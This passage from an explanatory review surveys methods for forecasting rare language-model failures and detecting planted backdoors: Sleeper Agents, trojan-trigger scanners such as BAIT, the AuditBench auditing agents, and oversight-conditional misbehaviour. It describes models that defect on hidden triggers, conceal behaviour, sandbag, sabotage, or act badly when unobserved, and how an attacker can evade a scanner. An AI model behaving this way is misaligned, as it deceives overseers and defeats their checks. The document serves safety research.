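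When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the older methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. A safety tester might prefer that bias, but a method can also avoid underestimates by always reporting a large number.

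The splitting method seldom gives an estimate of zero because it can reach activations that no real text would produce. This is also its weakness, since part of the estimated probability may come from impossible inputs.

Splitting can also work with outputs alone if the behaviour varies by degree. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score the severity of each answer and concentrate their queries on progressively worse ones. They applied this to excessive use of computing resources in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 queries. Their probabilities are for prompts generated by a separate language model, so they are useful for comparing models but do not give failure rates in deployment.

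| Study | Source of rarity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, main experiments | Queries | Output probabilities |
| Jones and colleagues, smaller experiment | Queries and answers | Outputs only |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Model internals |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers | Logits of the model and of an unsafe copy |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Model internals |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Inputs | Model internals |
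| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Outputs only |

### A model that defeats the forecast

Extrapolation assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from tested inputs to untested ones. This assumption fails in a simple case. Suppose a safe model has an elicitation probability of zero on every input, and a second model is identical except that it always defects on one trigger, which has a probability of one in a million under the test distribution.

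Suppose a tester draws 1,000 queries and can measure the elicitation probability of each one exactly. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the trigger is not among them, in which case all 1,000 measurements are zero for both models. Any forecast calculated from those measurements must then be the same for both, even though the second model is almost certain to defect in ten million uses with inputs from the same distribution.

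Real language models give a tiny probability to almost any answer, so exact zeros are unrealistic, but the argument works equally well without them. Suppose both models have small elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries, and the highest is 10⁻²⁰ among 100 queries and 10⁻¹⁹ among 1,000. Extending the line through these values gives a highest probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ among ten million queries. This may be accurate for the safe model, but the true figure for the other model is almost certainly 1.

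Extreme value theory doesn't rule out a model that defects on one query in a million. Its result about maxima applies only to distributions with a sufficiently regular upper tail, and a lump of probability at the very top violates that condition. A tester with 1,000 queries cannot check for a lump that small.

The other methods fail on this model in different ways. Importance sampling on an ordinary prompt correctly estimates that the model almost never defects on that prompt, but gives no information about the trigger. Importance sampling over inputs returns zero unless its search finds the trigger. Splitting needs a score that rises as the search approaches the trigger, but here the score stays flat until the search finds it. Weakening the model's refusals would make it comply with more harmful requests, but might not make defections unrelated to refusal more common.

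The assumption is more plausible for failures that come from imperfect safety training. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. One request had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while the most successful of its 25 rewordings had a chance of 0.19. Failure rates therefore take many values between "almost never" and "often", from which a tester can estimate a trend, although testers can learn little about a topic from a few wordings.

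They also used estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions matched well. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. Neither they nor Jones and colleagues tested models with planted triggers, so the experiments don't show how the methods would perform on a model with a hidden trigger.

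Some triggered defections might still be predictable. If the chance that Hilton's model defects rose gradually as the evidence for the year 2032 got stronger, a tester with access to output probabilities could see that chance rise from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹ on moderately convincing articles and extrapolate to more convincing ones. There would be no such trend if the model switched abruptly at some level of confidence, and a tester who has seen only ordinary queries can't tell which kind of model it is.

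Jones and colleagues suggest using forecasts alongside direct searches for bad inputs, because the two methods fail in different ways. A search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, or find nothing because it covers the wrong inputs. A forecast doesn't require guessing where the failures are, but it relies on the observed trend continuing. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many queries as were in the test set, and assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

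### Estimating without finding an input

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the model, without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could measure a rate this low, but a tester who can see the features needs only a few thousand inputs to estimate how often each one is active.

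The center's researchers describe doing this for a whole network by passing a probability distribution through it layer by layer. In the simplest version, they approximate the activations at each layer by a multivariate normal distribution and calculate the mean and covariance that the next layer would produce. The final distribution gives a probability for the catastrophic output.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the shape assumed for the tail. Under a normal distribution, an activation exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion inputs. Under a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which looks similar near the middle, an activation exceeds that threshold about 27,000 times as often. The choice of distribution matters because activations in language models tend to have heavy tails.

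The center's researchers consider the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, and give a two-layer example. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the result. The second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two results agree. They always do, but an estimator that cannot model the function treats the results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of agreement as one half. The researchers therefore think a good method must model all the layers together.

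Researchers pursue the idea despite these problems because it could detect dangers that no search can find. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives another reason, which is that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate that doesn't require finding bad inputs would give them a new way to make a model safer.

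Analyzing a model's weights alone is not enough to determine how often it will defect, because the rate also depends on what people write to it. Suppose a model defects when a message has three features, each found in one message in a thousand. If the features are independent, the model will defect on one message in a billion, but if they always occur together, it will defect on one in a thousand.

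Here too, the center's standard is that an estimate need only use information available to the training process. If the model has learned that the features go together, the estimator should be able to extract that from the weights. That may be enough for a scheming model, which needs some information about when its opportunity will come. It helps much less with accidental faults, because a model may have no information about how often users will trigger one.

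It is also unclear what it means for a model or a training process to "know" a probability. If it means a belief that the model uses in its plans, the tester has to extract that belief from a model that may hide it. The center already studies this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, but has not solved it. Passing distributions through a network doesn't obviously help, since the belief may be present when the model plans on a single input.

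The input distribution is also hard to specify, because it must be broad enough to include the dangerous inputs and realistic enough that the model doesn't classify them as tests. For a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, even a perfectly accurate estimate of the failure rate would be astronomically small, so training the model to lower it would have almost no effect.

The most basic doubt is whether such estimates are possible for realistic behaviour. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of a single output token on random text. A catastrophic plan may take thousands of tokens, and a model can arrive at it in many ways. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

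The center can reply that it doesn't need precise numbers, since even a rough estimate might distinguish a deceptive model from one that would cause a catastrophe only by accident. A developer could also train the model to lower the estimate without treating it as a true probability, but this may teach the model to fool the estimator instead of making it safer.

Experiments so far give the center limited support. Activation extrapolation performed worse than importance sampling in experiments by the researchers who developed it, although *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later found that another method based on activations could do better. The same paper describes 2026 work by a group including Hilton and Christiano, in which estimates made without sampling were sometimes more accurate than random sampling, even for rare events. That work used wide networks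 with random weights, which had not been trained and so had no opportunity to learn a trigger.

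## Experiments in searching for hidden failures

When a search of an ordinary model finds no failures, researchers can't tell whether the model has none or the search missed them. They therefore test search methods on models with known failures, usually ones they planted, and count how many each method misses.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018), an early study, searched for rare catastrophic failures that nobody had planted, in trained agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid. Random testing could miss these failures altogether, and they were too rare to train a search program on. The researchers therefore trained the program on the failures of weaker agents and used it to pick situations in which the stronger agent was likely to fail. This search found failures several orders of magnitude faster than random testing. For example, if an agent fails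 in one random episode in 100,000, a thousandfold speedup means finding a failure in about 100 episodes on average.

This search needs records of weaker agents, which developers have from earlier stages of training but outside testers usually lack. It also depends on strong and weak agents failing in similar situations. That is plausible for a humanoid that has learned to fall less often. But if somebody plants a trigger at the end of training, earlier versions of the agent do not respond to it, so their failures do not help testers find it.

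### Retraining on the failures a search finds

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted triggers in language models and then tried to remove the resulting behaviour with safety training, including adversarial training. For the adversarial training, a red team looked for prompts that produced the behaviour without the trigger, and the researchers trained the models to behave well on those prompts. The models learned to do this but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built their test models in the same way, note that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

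Suppose a developer retrains a model on the failures found in one search, and the share of red-team prompts that expose the model falls from one in ten to one in 10,000. The number of prompts needed for a 95 per cent chance of exposing it rises from 29 to about 30,000, but the trigger is as dangerous as before. The developer therefore needs a different kind of search to check the retrained model.

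### Strings that work but that nobody planted

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received language models containing trojans (backdoors) and had to find the planted triggers from the outputs they produced. Entrants were much better at finding some string that produced the right output than at recovering the planted one. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this competition and a later one that the standard methods struggle to reconstruct real triggers.

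Prompt-optimization methods adjust a prompt token by token to make a chosen output more likely, usually using gradients. Any string that produces forbidden behaviour counts as a hit, so these methods can also succeed on models without planted triggers, because ordinary training leaves accidental weaknesses. A search that finds such strings in both clean and poisoned models cannot show which models have a planted trigger.

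Bhasin and colleagues tried to distinguish real triggers from accidental strings in five models from the later competition, whose planted triggers made them give harmful answers. They changed a few characters in each string, or added a harmless phrase to it, and measured how much the harmfulness of the answers changed. The real triggers kept more of their effect. This measure ranked a real trigger above an accidental string about 90 per cent of the time with added phrases and 84 per cent with changed characters. The test is useful only if the real trigger is already among the candidates.

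### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

A planted trigger can be almost any text, but many backdoors always produce the same response. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for that response. The method needs 20 ordinary prompts, the probability of each possible next token, and the ability to write the start of the model's answer, but not the model's weights.

The method tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to all 20 prompts. It then extends the answer one token at a time, choosing tokens that are probable on average across the prompts. A clean model usually continues differently for each prompt. If the answer starts with the first token of a planted response, a poisoned model tends to complete that response regardless of the prompt. The method flags a model when the average probability of the tokens in some sequence exceeds 0.9.

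This works because training on a fixed response links its tokens to each other as well as to the trigger. The opening words of the planted response are rare in clean training data, so in training the rest of the response nearly always follows them. Let a be the average probability that the model gives the whole response, which is k tokens long, when the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average probability of the t-th token, given the earlier ones, on arbitrary training prompts. Unless poisoned examples are extremely scarce in the training data, their bound is close to

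a^((t+1)/k)

For a = 0.8 and k = 10, this is at least 0.78 for every token. The proof assumes that the planted response never occurs in clean data and that the model learns all its tokens about equally well.

With only 20 prompts, the estimated probabilities can be misleading. One planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the estimated probability of "have" was 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are". With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. The method therefore looks one token further ahead when several candidates have similar probabilities. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" reached only 0.17.

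Trying every starting token on 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about five million for Gemma's 256,000. Longer sequences take more queries, though the method abandons unpromising ones early. Without using the links between tokens, a search for a seven-token response would have to cover about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities, even with the smaller vocabulary.

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models. In the main group of 122 open models, the published scores imply that the method missed one poisoned model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It correctly classified 20 larger models and eight models used to test four newer attacks. The other three were OpenAI models that the researchers poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The method flagged all three and recovered two of the planted responses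 exactly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own poisoned models, with detection rates of 43 per cent for small Qwen models, 77 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 92 per cent for Phi-4-mini. The method often settled on a harmless sequence that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed another language model to judge which sequences were suspicious.

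An attacker who knows about the method can try to weaken the links between the response's tokens. Shen and colleagues got one model just below the threshold this way, but only by altering 40 per cent of the training examples. The model's quality on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and it gave the planted response to about a tenth of prompts without the trigger, so about 30 ordinary prompts would probably have exposed it.

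The method is much less suited to backdoors without a fixed response. A model that writes insecure code when triggered may write different code each time, so there may be no single sequence to complete.

### Triggers in memorised text

Bhasin and colleagues' scanner recovers the trigger as well as the response. They tested it on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 that had memorised each trigger and its response as a single passage. One trigger was the sentence "The books have been translated into 64 languages". The model reproduced this sentence when starting from "The books", but not from "The" or "books" alone.

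The scanner compares the suspect model with a clean Llama 2 and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability has risen most, about 2 per cent of the vocabulary. It pairs each with four common starting tokens, has the model generate about 2,400 short texts from these pairs, and keeps the texts with a run of at least five tokens that the model produced with near certainty. It then alters those texts and checks which still lead to the same response. The scanner needs the model's raw token scores but not its weights.

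The scanner separated six poisoned models from six clean ones without error. A variant that follows several continuations at once had an accuracy score of 0.97, which corresponds to ranking one of the 36 pairs of poisoned and clean models incorrectly. This happened because a clean model reproduced a harmless sequence with high confidence.

One of the scanner's checks may not carry over to other backdoors. The check accepts a candidate as a real trigger if adding a phrase such as "Reply in English" greatly changes the response. In the competition models, the effects of real triggers changed less than those of false ones. A tester would have to know the kind of backdoor to decide which rule to apply. Bhasin and colleagues also warn that their approach may do badly when only the complete trigger works, as in the 2023 challenge.

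The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues searches for candidate triggers in 510 texts sampled from the model, without being given the trigger or the response. The average share of these texts that contained the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 per cent across model families and tasks, so the main difficulty is identifying which string is the trigger. Ranking the candidates is the only step that needs access to the model's internals, because it uses attention weights. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the outputs change.

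| Test | Access | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, main group | Token probabilities | All but one | One |
| Bhasin and colleagues, best variant | Token scores and a clean model | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Weights | 5 of 6 | Not reported |

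Some of these successes occurred because the trigger works even when incomplete. In six of the 36 fixed-response models that Bullwinkel and colleagues detected, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger but produced the planted response at least 95 per cent of the time. One of these candidates was only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar. In a model trained to write insecure code, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

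The scanner missed five fixed-response models, two of them because the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, pieces of the planted response ranked above the trigger. A tester could probably have exposed those three by trying every candidate instead of the top ten, which would take more queries but would not require attention weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to 21 per cent. A low rate matters because Bullwinkel and colleagues want to scan large public collections of models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about ten false alarms for every real backdoor.

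### Audits by AI agents

The scanners look for particular signs of a backdoor, whereas an auditor talks to a model and tries to work out what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with human auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In the other, teams with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

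AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the experiment many times. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes about 25,000 tokens while investigating a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of them is right.

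With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool used another model to write many opening passages, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. Every audited model had a planted behaviour, so these results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

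The agent's success rate varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary chat, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it was also given summaries from Petri, a program that turns 106 prepared scenarios into long conversations, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37. The agent relied on the summaries and explored less by itself.

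One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. At that rate, a developer would need 47 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With a tool that wrote the beginnings of the model's answers, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so two runs would be enough.

Memorised training data helped here too. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

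Agents do not always make good use of such evidence. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the automatically written passages. In another case, an internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

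Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing its models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the two benign models. The task was easier than AuditBench because the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Finding all three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent.

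### Detecting a behaviour without finding its trigger

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a thousand queries per model revealed nothing. They trained five small models to misbehave when told in the system prompt that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that behaved well under the same prompts.

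The researchers tried ten attacks on every model, with 100 answers per attack. In half of the attacks, they wrote the start of the model's answer, and in the other half they asked the model to speak as a character other than an assistant. The hidden behaviour appeared about equally often in the poisoned models and the controls. A tester who suspected that the behaviour depended on oversight could probably have exposed the poisoned models by telling them in a few prompts that nobody was watching, so the attacks failed more because of the choice of prompts than because of their number.

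Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 open examples of the unwanted behaviour while changing only 5 per cent of its parameters. The models that already had the behaviour under a certain condition learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did, because they only had to drop the condition. When the researchers changed too few parameters, neither group learned anything, and when they changed too many, both learned equally well.

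To use this method, the tester needs permission to train the model, which goes beyond black-box testing as defined here, although some companies sell fine-tuning without revealing the weights. The tester also has to guess the behaviour and supply examples of it. The result does not identify the trigger, so it gives no estimate of how often the behaviour would occur in deployment. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

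They also tried it on a behaviour that nobody had planted. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) had used automated searches to find more than 1,300 unexpected behaviour patterns in language models. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5 per cent of the parameters produced 64 per cent of the full effect for false claims about code, and none for the other two behaviours.

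The agreement between two such different methods is some evidence that both detected a real difference. The miss rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how many other unexpected behaviours the model has.

### How well planted triggers represent real ones

Most of the successful scanners rely on side effects of how researchers plant triggers. In the fixed-response models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger and the same response. This repetition probably explains why the models reproduce the trigger when sampled, and why a few of its characters are enough to set off the response.

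A model whose own reasoning led it to defect in 2032 would have no poisoned examples to memorise. It might also defect differently each time, so BAIT would have no fixed response to complete. An attacker who wrote a signature check directly into the weights, as in the provably undetectable backdoors discussed earlier, would not need poisoned examples either.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental fault would not have had this training. Many wordings can often trigger an accidental fault, since nobody has trained the model to limit it to one trigger. The large number of patterns in WeirdChat suggests that automated search can find many accidental faults.

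Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed gradually, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations. Kane and colleagues cite *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, as evidence that audits can miss misaligned behaviour.

AuditBench measures how much the method of planting a behaviour affects detection. When the researchers planted behaviours with documents describing them and used the milder training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 51.3 per cent across tools. It averaged 22.2 per cent when they used example conversations and stronger training against confession. They planted the same 14 behaviours in both groups of models. On the harder models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, although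 text completion reached 86.6 per cent on the easier ones. A miss rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour can therefore be far too low for another, and researchers do not know which kind most resembles behaviours that models acquire by themselves.
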